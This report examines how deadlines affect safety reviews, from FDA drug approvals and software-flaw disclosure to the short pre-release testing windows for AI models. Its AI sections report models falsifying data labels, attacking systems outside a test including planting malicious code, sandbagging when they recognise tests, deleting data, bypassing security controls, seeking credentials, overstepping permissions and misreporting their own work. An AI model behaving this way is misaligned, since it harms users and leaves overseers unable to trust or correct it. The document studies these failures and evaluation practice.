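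But medicines reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews, possibly because drugs with clear evidence can be approved quickly without a rushed review. A priority drug approved just before its six-month deadline falls into both the short-review and the pre-deadline groups. If the two ratios multiply, as they normally do in this kind of statistical model, the combined ratio for such a drug is about 0.9, so it would have no excess risk. The extra risk would then come mainly from the longer reviews of standard drugs. However, Carpenter and colleagues found a similar effect for priority and standard drugs on all their measures except discontinued dosage forms.

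A study from the same year found no deadline effect. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs, of which 11 had a safety withdrawal and 30 a new boxed warning. Neither the timing of the approval decision nor the size of the clinical trials predicted these problems. Two of the researchers, Michael Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, had also written the published objection to the 2008 study.

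Part of the disagreement may come from what each team counted. Almost half of the events in Downing's study were safety communications, which Schick and colleagues left out. Downing's team also included biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms), which had more safety problems than other drugs.

Schick and colleagues concluded that reviewers could not have foreseen the later problems from the information they had, and so might not have been able to prevent them. This would support the learn-from-use position, because a longer review of the same information would achieve little. But the study tested only easily quantified facts, such as trial size and review time. A reviewer who read the whole application closely might have noticed signs of trouble.

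*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, makes a broader comparison of all drugs before and after the 1992 law, and finds no significant difference in how often they needed boxed warnings. This result is compatible with a deadline effect, because the law provided money as well as setting deadlines. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so the average review could have improved even as last-minute reviews got worse.

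Begosh and colleagues also found that drugs with many early prescriptions were more likely to receive a boxed warning. The simplest explanation is that more side effects come to light when more people take a drug, as the learn-from-use position would predict.

Overall, the studies suggest that approval just before a deadline carries a moderately higher risk, closer to Downing's doubling than to the sevenfold odds reported in 2012. A scoping review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes only a potential link between deadlines and the quality of decisions.

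### How a deadline could weaken a review

Everyone can see immediately when the FDA misses a deadline, but the harm from approving a drug too hastily may take years to emerge. In Downing's study, the median time to the first safety problem was 4.2 years. An agency that cares about its budget and reputation therefore has a stronger reason to be on time than to spend another month on its doubts. Once the deadline has passed, the drug can no longer count towards the target, and the reason to hurry largely disappears. This fits the sharp fall in approvals after the deadline.

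The damage probably occurs late in the review, when the FDA writes the drug's label and consults outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time for these steps and rushed to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to consult an advisory committee about a drug under the deadline system than before it. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also seemed less likely to go to a committee than those approved at other times, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models.

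A reviewer can be right to approve a drug and still do harm by rushing the review, because errors may remain in the label. The label states the dose, who should not take the drug, and which other medicines are dangerous to take with it. A mistake in any of these can injure patients who would have been safe with better instructions.

The main alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. If reviewers approve the straightforward ones early, the drugs left near the deadline will be riskier than average even if nobody rushes. The studies compare drugs for the same disease and with the same priority status to limit this problem. But they cannot measure every doubt a reviewer had, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that an observational study cannot eliminate the problem.

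Even if deadlines raise the risk, patients may still be better off with them. A sick person benefits from getting an effective drug a year earlier, and none of these studies weighs that benefit against the harm.

### Rushing when there is no official deadline

Reviewers also seem to hurry to meet dates that nobody has set for them. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) covers 3,312 American approvals since 1980 and 4,871 from Europe and East Asia. December accounted for 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

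Approvals also rose in the last third of each month. They rose before holidays too, but only in places that celebrate them. American approvals increased in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year. The researchers knew of no agency that had to reach a December target, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Their explanation is that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break.

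In both the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December led to about 20% more reports of suspected side effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, although the American estimate is only just distinguishable from chance. For drugs approved at the end of a month, the excess was about 24% in the United States and 8% in Europe.

The December excess was larger in years when a greater share of approvals fell in December. When that share was nine percentage points higher, December drugs had about 10% more reports each, as one would expect if reviewers had less time for each drug.

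Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators save complicated drugs for the end of the year, and found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others. They also checked whether companies time their applications to get an easy December review. Drugs whose application dates made them due for a decision in December had no more side-effect reports than others, which counts against the idea.

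The same result raises a doubt about their explanation. If the rush makes drugs less safe, some of the extra harm should appear among drugs due in December, since they should be more likely to get a December decision. Its absence may be because many reviews finish early or late, but the check leaves the cause less certain than the December pattern alone suggests.

The researchers estimated how many deaths the rush might cause. The United States and Europe approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug has 1,200 side-effect reports. A 20% increase in reports for these drugs would add roughly 18,500. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which implies about 1,400 deaths a year. Under other assumptions, the estimate rises to 9,000. These estimates are rough because a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused the harm.

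The calculation also leaves out the patients who gained from earlier access. If regulators are normally too cautious, a laxer review could do more good than harm. But then it would make more sense to relax the standard all year than only before the holidays.

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies. A regulator could limit the approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous eleven months. Or it could put drugs approved in a busy period into a "holding tank" and review them again in early January, before allowing their sale. This second review would add a short delay and take place when reviewers are under less pressure.

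### Disclosure deadlines for software flaws

In software security, the deadline falls on the company that has to make the repair. The idea is that a company has little reason to hurry while only it and the person who found the flaw know about it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that making a flaw public made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear on any given day.

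The researchers' shared data, which cover 2001 to 2003, are harder to interpret than this number makes them seem. In a simple plot in Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), companies took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. Its explanation is that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies fix those first. In the post's analysis adjusting for severity, patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer, with a large difference for minor flaws and a small one for severe flaws.

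The blog's interpretation of its result seems to be backwards. Its statistical model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive coefficient for private reports means that their patches came faster. For a flaw of average severity, the published coefficients imply that companies patched privately reported flaws faster in 2001 and 2002, and publicly disclosed ones faster in 2003. The model is rough and explains little of the variation, so it does not refute Arora and colleagues' findings. But it shows how much the answer depends on how researchers adjust for severity and year.

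These studies concern publication itself. A disclosure deadline adds a threat of publication, which can work even if the finder never carries it out. The best-known example comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Under its *90+30 policy*, a company has 90 days to produce a patch. If the company misses that deadline, the team publishes the details immediately. A company that is nearly finished can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets only seven days.

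Most companies meet these dates. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reports that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported to them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw missed its deadline in 2021, although 14% needed the extra two weeks. There is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, so some of the improvement may have come from better repair processes that companies would have adopted anyway.

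Patches made quickly can be bad, and Project Zero has changed its rules several times with this in mind. The team used to choose whether to publish a flaw's details after 90 days or once the company had fixed it. According to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, it then began to wait the full 90 days by default, even if a patch came early. It now aimed for thorough patches and more users installing them, as well as speed. If a fix is incomplete, the team sends it back under the original report instead of opening a new one, so a company gains little from a hasty repair.

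The next change addressed users who had not yet installed the patch. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reports that the team adds 30 days before it publishes technical details that could help attackers. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described a delay that this did not solve, which occurs before the patch reaches users. Many products contain software from other companies, and the company that wrote a faulty component may have a fix ready before the makers of the finished products have passed it on to their customers.

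Project Zero therefore began a trial in July 2025 in which it announces within a week that it has reported a flaw. CyberScoop reported that the notice names the product and the company responsible for it, and gives the dates of the report and the 90-day deadline. Product makers then know early to expect a fix, and outsiders can see whether the company is keeping to its deadline while there is still time to complain.

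### Time pressure on testers, and a faster release schedule

*Time Pressure: A Controlled Experiment of Test Case Development and Requirements Review* (2014), by Mika Mäntylä and colleagues, comes closer than the studies above to isolating what time pressure does to a person checking a product. Fifty-four participants wrote software tests and looked for defects in a description of what a program should do. Each task had a version with time pressure and one without, and the researchers analysed 97 sets of results.

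People under time pressure got more done per hour. The gain was large for writing tests (1.3 standard deviations) and medium-sized for finding defects (0.65). The experiment found no significant fall in total quality or rise in frustration. This is the best support here for the idea that a deadline makes people stop putting off their checks.

With 54 people, however, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of quality. The researchers recommend only moderate pressure, for short periods, on well-structured and straightforward tasks. Writing tests from a clear description is such a task, unlike looking for a kind of failure that nobody has described, where extra pressure might well push people towards the checks they already know how to do.

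In 2011 Mozilla stopped releasing major versions of its Firefox web browser roughly once a year and began releasing one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (2012), by Foutse Khomh and colleagues, compared versions from before and after the change. Under the faster schedule, users did not experience significantly more bugs after release and developers fixed bugs sooner, but the program crashed earlier in a session.

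Part of the reason may be that the new schedule's fixed dates did not force developers to release unfinished work, since a feature could wait six weeks for the next version. Missing a yearly release would have meant a much longer wait, which gives developers a stronger reason to include work before it is ready. Each version also contained fewer changes, so the source of a new fault was easier to find.

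The study is modest evidence that frequent fixed release dates can work. It covers only one project during the move to faster releases, and the comparison was not randomised. Mozilla changed other parts of its process at about the same time, and newer versions of a browser differ from older ones in many ways besides their schedule.

### Why the deadlines had different effects

The results make more sense if we compare the deadlines by who loses when the work is late and whether poor work can get through on time.

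| Deadline | Who loses if the work is late | Can unfinished work get through? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review date | The FDA, immediately | Yes, a hurried review can end in approval | Approvals bunch before the date, probably with more safety problems |
| End of the month or year | Nobody, officially | Yes, in the same way | Approvals bunch, with more reports of side effects |
| Project Zero's 90 days | The software company and its customers | Sometimes, but the team can reject an incomplete patch | Nearly all patches arrive in time |
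| Firefox's six-week schedule | The developers of the late feature, slightly | Less often, because the feature can wait for the next version | No significant increase in bugs, but earlier crashes |

The FDA's deadline rewards timely decisions, and timeliness is much easier to check than quality. Reviewers who are short of time also have a reason to lean towards approval, because few people object to an approval until someone gets hurt.

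Project Zero's deadline works better because an outsider who understands the flaw can test the patch. The company cannot satisfy the team for long by announcing a repair that doesn't work.

This suggests a narrower claim, that a deadline can make people finish a check when someone independent can tell whether they finished it and when failing it stops the product or feature from going out. An AI developer with a visible release date and a standard it can quietly relax is in the same position as the FDA, except that the developer also earns money from the release.

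### What does not carry over to AI models

In the drug studies, the deadline shortened the review but not the trials. Companies had usually tested a drug in people for five to ten years before the FDA's review began, so the evidence was complete however long the review took. At an AI company, a launch date can shorten the tests themselves. The drug figures may therefore understate the harm from a rushed AI release, but they don't show by how much.

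A drug also stays the same after approval. Doctors can change how they prescribe it, and the FDA can change its label, but nobody can repair the molecule. An AI developer can change its model within days, but constant change makes mistakes harder to study. Researchers followed each drug for years to find its side effects, while an AI company may have replaced its model several times before a slowly developing harm becomes visible.

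The harm from AI models is also hard to count. The FDA and European regulators collect reports of side effects in public databases, and a boxed warning or withdrawal is an official event with a date. Without similar records for AI models, nobody could repeat the comparison of last-minute and other approvals.

The software evidence concerns flaws that a programmer can locate and repair. An ordinary security flaw is often an error in a few lines of code, and a test can confirm that a patch has fixed it. A harmful behavior in an AI model may not be traceable to one place. If a developer trains the model to refuse one dangerous request, a reworded version may still succeed. Under a 90-day limit, the developer could quickly fix the published example and leave the wider weakness in place, and an outside tester would find it harder to prove that the repair was incomplete.

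How soon a fix protects users depends on who runs the model. If the developer runs it, one update reaches every user immediately, so the 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing patches are unnecessary. With an open-weight model, publishing the flaw on a fixed date would warn honest users, but it would also tell attackers about a weakness that the developer cannot remove from their copies.

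## How long AI models are tested before release, and what the tests miss

A launch date can shorten an AI developer's tests. Developers seldom publish how long their own staff spent testing, but some system cards and external evaluators' reports give dates for the external tests. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to find the testing periods disclosed up to April 2026 and spot-checked its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a figure for a later release.

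Several evaluators appear repeatedly in this report. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio tests them for dangerous biological knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies.

| Version and release | Evaluator | First access before release | Time spent testing |
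|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before | Up to 6 months, by one anonymous account |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Within 7 days of access |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 days | 8 days |
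| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | Not stated | 1 week, with at least 2 to 3 days of attacks on the safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | 12 days | Not stated, but less than 12 days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | Not stated | 3 days |

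Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (four weeks) of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Apart from GPT-4, only GPT-5 comes close to that. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released it on 7 August, so METR had exactly 20 business days if its access lasted until the day before release. It sent its preliminary results on 1 August, so it had done most of its work in about 17 business days. The eight-day periods for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each included only six weekdays.

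These figures don't by themselves show that anyone broke the Code. Developers can comply with EU law in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Enforcement also began only in August 2026. The guideline sets a length for evaluations in general, so a company might meet it through longer tests by its own staff. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, developers are exempt from using external evaluators if their model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

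Testing times rose for one evaluator and fell for another. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. UK AISI had eight days with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 but three working days with Opus 4.6. These figures can't give an industry average, because the evaluators were doing different jobs and many releases have no published figure.

The number of days spent testing is also an incomplete measure of the effort involved. Microsoft had more than 70 experts attack GPT-5 over several weeks, which is far more work than a small nonprofit can do in the same time. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so this was not an independent test.

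### GPT-4, GPT-4o and a fixed launch date

In 2025, anonymous sources told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to test OpenAI's newest models, compared with up to six months for GPT-4, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A person familiar with the GPT-4 testing said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months in. OpenAI replied that it had automated some tests, which made them faster, and that it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks.

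If some of GPT-4's dangers took two months to find, a 20-day test at the same pace would have missed them. But testers in 2022 had to invent many of their methods, and testers now can run the same checks automatically in hours. OpenAI's reply is therefore reasonable for dangers that testers already know how to check for, but less convincing for new ones, because people still have to think of the test. The source didn't say what the dangers were, or whether they were still present in the version OpenAI released.

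OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (Washington Examiner, 2024), which draws on Washington Post reporting, says members of the safety team revealed that the company had compressed its safety testing into a single week to meet that date. OpenAI had begun practice runs only weeks before, and it told its Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

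A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, confirmed that the timing had been "squeezed". The team member said this had not been "the best way to do it" and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. Windows Central reported that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before the safety team ran its tests. "We basically failed at the process," one source said.

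Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, answered that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had initially withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work. Soon after the launch, Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment research, resigned and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

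According to OpenAI's system card, external testers worked with successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, starting about ten weeks before the launch. The staff's account can also be true, because the external testers were attacking unfinished versions while the preparedness team was running a set of formal tests that the company needed to complete before it shipped. The external work continued for about six weeks after the launch, which fits Held's statement about the features held back.

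The launch date did make OpenAI finish its planned tests, as the deadline claim predicts. But once a company has invited guests to a launch party, only a very bad test result would stop the launch. The staff did not identify a dangerous fault that the short test missed, so the case is better evidence of a low standard for release than of harm to users.

### What evaluators could not do in a few days

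A short test can leave the evaluator with no conclusion. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of the model. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without a formal assessment from Apollo.

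Some outside scrutiny came after the launch. In March, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had argued that it found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. Apollo's experiments might have helped check the second claim. A review in March could improve the next version or prompt a rollback, but it came too late to affect the decision to release.

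Apollo reported results for GPT-6 Astra after three days of testing. For two of those days, it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Apollo found little misbehavior but considered this weak evidence about whether the model was safe, partly because the testing period was short.

### Faults that occur rarely

More testing time helps if a fault is rare and the evaluator can run only a fixed number of tests a day. In one of Apollo's tests, a model labels data in a simulated study of AI welfare. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run the test on Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

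Apollo could do 10,000 runs because OpenAI gave it high-throughput access, so an evaluator with enough computing power can make up for a short testing window. If OpenAI had limited Apollo to 100 runs a day, the same test would have taken more than three months.

More runs don't help, though, if the test leaves out the conditions that cause the fault. UK AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated computer network, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software that other people used. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. When a small change in wording ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs, about 30 times less often.

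OpenAI ran a similar test, giving models very hard hacking problems and planting an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55% of runs, while Astra never did. In the system card, OpenAI warned against concluding from this that Astra no longer attacked things outside its task, because the test covered only two planted services. UK AISI's exercises show that the warning was justified, and that a different evaluator can reveal more than extra weeks of the same test would.

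### Models that notice they are being tested

Another possible explanation for AISI's result is that Astra attacked only when it knew the network was simulated. In its reasoning, it often considered whether the network was real, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If that explanation is right, the result is much weaker evidence of what Astra would do on the real internet. AISI was still running experiments to find out. It also pointed out that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before causing security incidents, so a model that believes it is in a test could still harm the public.

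Evaluators worry that a model may behave better during a test than it would in use. To check for this, they search its written reasoning for remarks that the situation seems artificial. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra made such remarks in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. These rates count only what the models write, so they may understate how often the models suspect a test. OpenAI also found that Astra could control what appeared in its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could.

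Models from more than one developer have this problem. Apollo found strong test awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, along with signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on some tests. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had seen. OpenAI and Apollo wrote in March 2026 that such awareness had already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

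The system card for OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra had shown, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The biology results were inconsistent. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress or slight declines, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and another evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. That is possible, but the results could also disagree because the evaluators used different tests.

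If a model recognizes that it is being tested, running the same test for another month only produces more unreliable results. Extra time is useful when evaluators spend it building more realistic tests or looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behavior, such as its training data. A few days is too short for either, so test awareness is a bigger problem when testing periods are short.

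### Changes made after the test

Evaluators often test an earlier version of a model than the one users get. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Further training after the evaluation can remove a fault the evaluator reported or introduce one nobody has looked for.

The safeguards can change late too. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against people seeking help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards to fix a problem. OpenAI said other outside testers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every serious attack they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test that configuration, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

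A fixed launch date leaves the least time to retest the last repairs. Discouraging late repairs would defeat the purpose of testing, which is to find and fix faults. A developer could instead freeze the version before the final tests and postpone the launch if it has to make another change.

Some evaluators do get the final version. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's full reasoning, and a version without the usual guardrails. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published about the model.

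### Predicting behavior from earlier conversations

Researchers can find out how much the tests miss by making a prediction before release and comparing it with what happens afterwards. OpenAI has done the most systematic work of this kind.

In December 2025, OpenAI described production evaluations, which use real conversations from earlier models, with identifying details removed, instead of scenarios invented by researchers. One aim was to make the tests harder for models to recognise. According to AI Productivity, GPT-5 classified 10% of standard evaluations as tests, and GPT-5.1 classified 4%. The rate for GPT-5 was substantially lower in production evaluations. OpenAI acknowledged that the method could still miss a model that was deliberately hiding its abilities.

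OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) develops the method further. OpenAI takes a past conversation, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader checks the new response for misbehavior. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how often each kind of misbehavior will occur after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4.

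OpenAI checked whether its simulation of deployment had missed any kinds of misbehavior, whether it correctly predicted which kinds would become more or less common, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in the GPT-5.4 part of the study the simulation was right 92% of the time about whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common, counting only kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

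The predicted rates were less exact. gmagazine reports that the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 conversations, the simulation might predict 15, or about 7. The worst predictions were wrong by a factor of about ten. The method still did better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. A developer could use it to notice that a common fault is getting much worse, but a tenfold error would matter a great deal for a fault that could kill someone.

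Only one new kind of misbehavior appeared during the period. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI's automated audit would have caught this before users encountered it, which supports testing models before release. But the audit uses conversations that people had with earlier models, so the example also supports the view that releasing one version can make the next one safer.

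The method is weaker when a new model can do things the old one couldn't, because people will start to use it for tasks that don't appear in the old conversations. Very rare dangers are also likely to be missing from those conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* accepts that developers still need traditional tests for such extreme cases.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applied the method to 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. The grader found 34 cases of serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission or bypassing security controls, 53% fewer than the 73 it found for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop is too large to be due to chance. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would probably not have appeared in a sample of this size.

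Here too, Astra showed more awareness of being tested. Its reasoning revealed this in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol, which suggests that openly expressed awareness does not explain the improvement. OpenAI considers the result more useful for predicting Astra's behavior inside the company than with the public, whose tasks are different.

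Even use inside the company can reveal failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on difficult problems for long periods. When a limited group of employees used it, it failed in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and improved the model and its monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI calls this a success for iterative deployment, although it learned these lessons before any public release.

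### The strain on evaluators in 2026

By the summer of 2026, some evaluators were saying that they had days to test a model, instead of the weeks they used to have. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* adds that evaluators often share a single connection to the model, with a usage limit. They soon reach the limit and cannot run large tests before the launch.

Good tests have also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Canal said the Russian and North Korean governments were bidding in the same market.

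Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. An evaluator may not get to test a model at all if it refuses a three-day window, and it may not be invited back if it publishes a harsh report.

A safety test itself became dangerous in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, argued that release was "no longer the important barrier for harm". He and others therefore want outside evaluators to start work while a model is still being trained. Evaluators would also be under less pressure from the launch date, because they could build their tests before the final version was ready.

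### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside their organisations. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and about as much access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted information.

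Most evaluators get less access than this. Anthropic is creating three levels, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio began at that level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November the company signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

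- Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
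- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The evaluators can see some of the checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records that OpenAI's own researchers use, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This improves on a three-day test through an API because the record of what a developer rewarded during training stays the same even if the model recognises a test and changes its answers.

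Critics nevertheless said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees matter because they can tell an evaluator what it is missing. OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

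Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview and can withhold information for reasons such as security or trade secrets. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

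More access also creates more work than a small team can handle. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

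Mowshowitz also noticed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The closest is a second study by Transluce, planned for early 2027 and lasting about eight weeks, in which OpenAI intends to share how test results affect its model release decisions.

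## Versions that developers held back

A safety test protects users only if a bad result can stop the launch. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but decided in September that it fell short on safety and never released it. The company released similar models in September (GPT-6 Astra) and November (GPT-6.2 Astra), which makes it possible to ask whether the wait led to a safer model.

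### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 was already well advanced when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A LessWrong post from that time, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, says GPT-6.1 existed and that most of its training could take as little as a week. OpenAI planned to offer it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its tool for programmers, but called off the release on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference.

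Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for telling users about the work it had done, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission. It also used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the model was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra.

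The two faults are worse together. Someone who asks a model to fix one program might not mind if it also changes a second, provided it mentions the change. If the model doesn't mention it, the user doesn't know there is anything to check or undo.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also less likely to give up when a task became difficult, an improvement that may have contributed to the problem. OpenAI calls this kind of giving up laziness, and Jain described a trade-off between avoiding it and staying within scope. When a lazy model lacks permission to open a file it needs, it stops immediately, while a persistent one looks for another way to finish the job, which might include using somebody else's password. Training that rewards the model for finishing tasks can also reward such workarounds, unless the grader checks how the model finished them.

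After holding back Astra, its most capable GPT-6.1 model, OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports. It still sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation, and kept Sol's prices for the next version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

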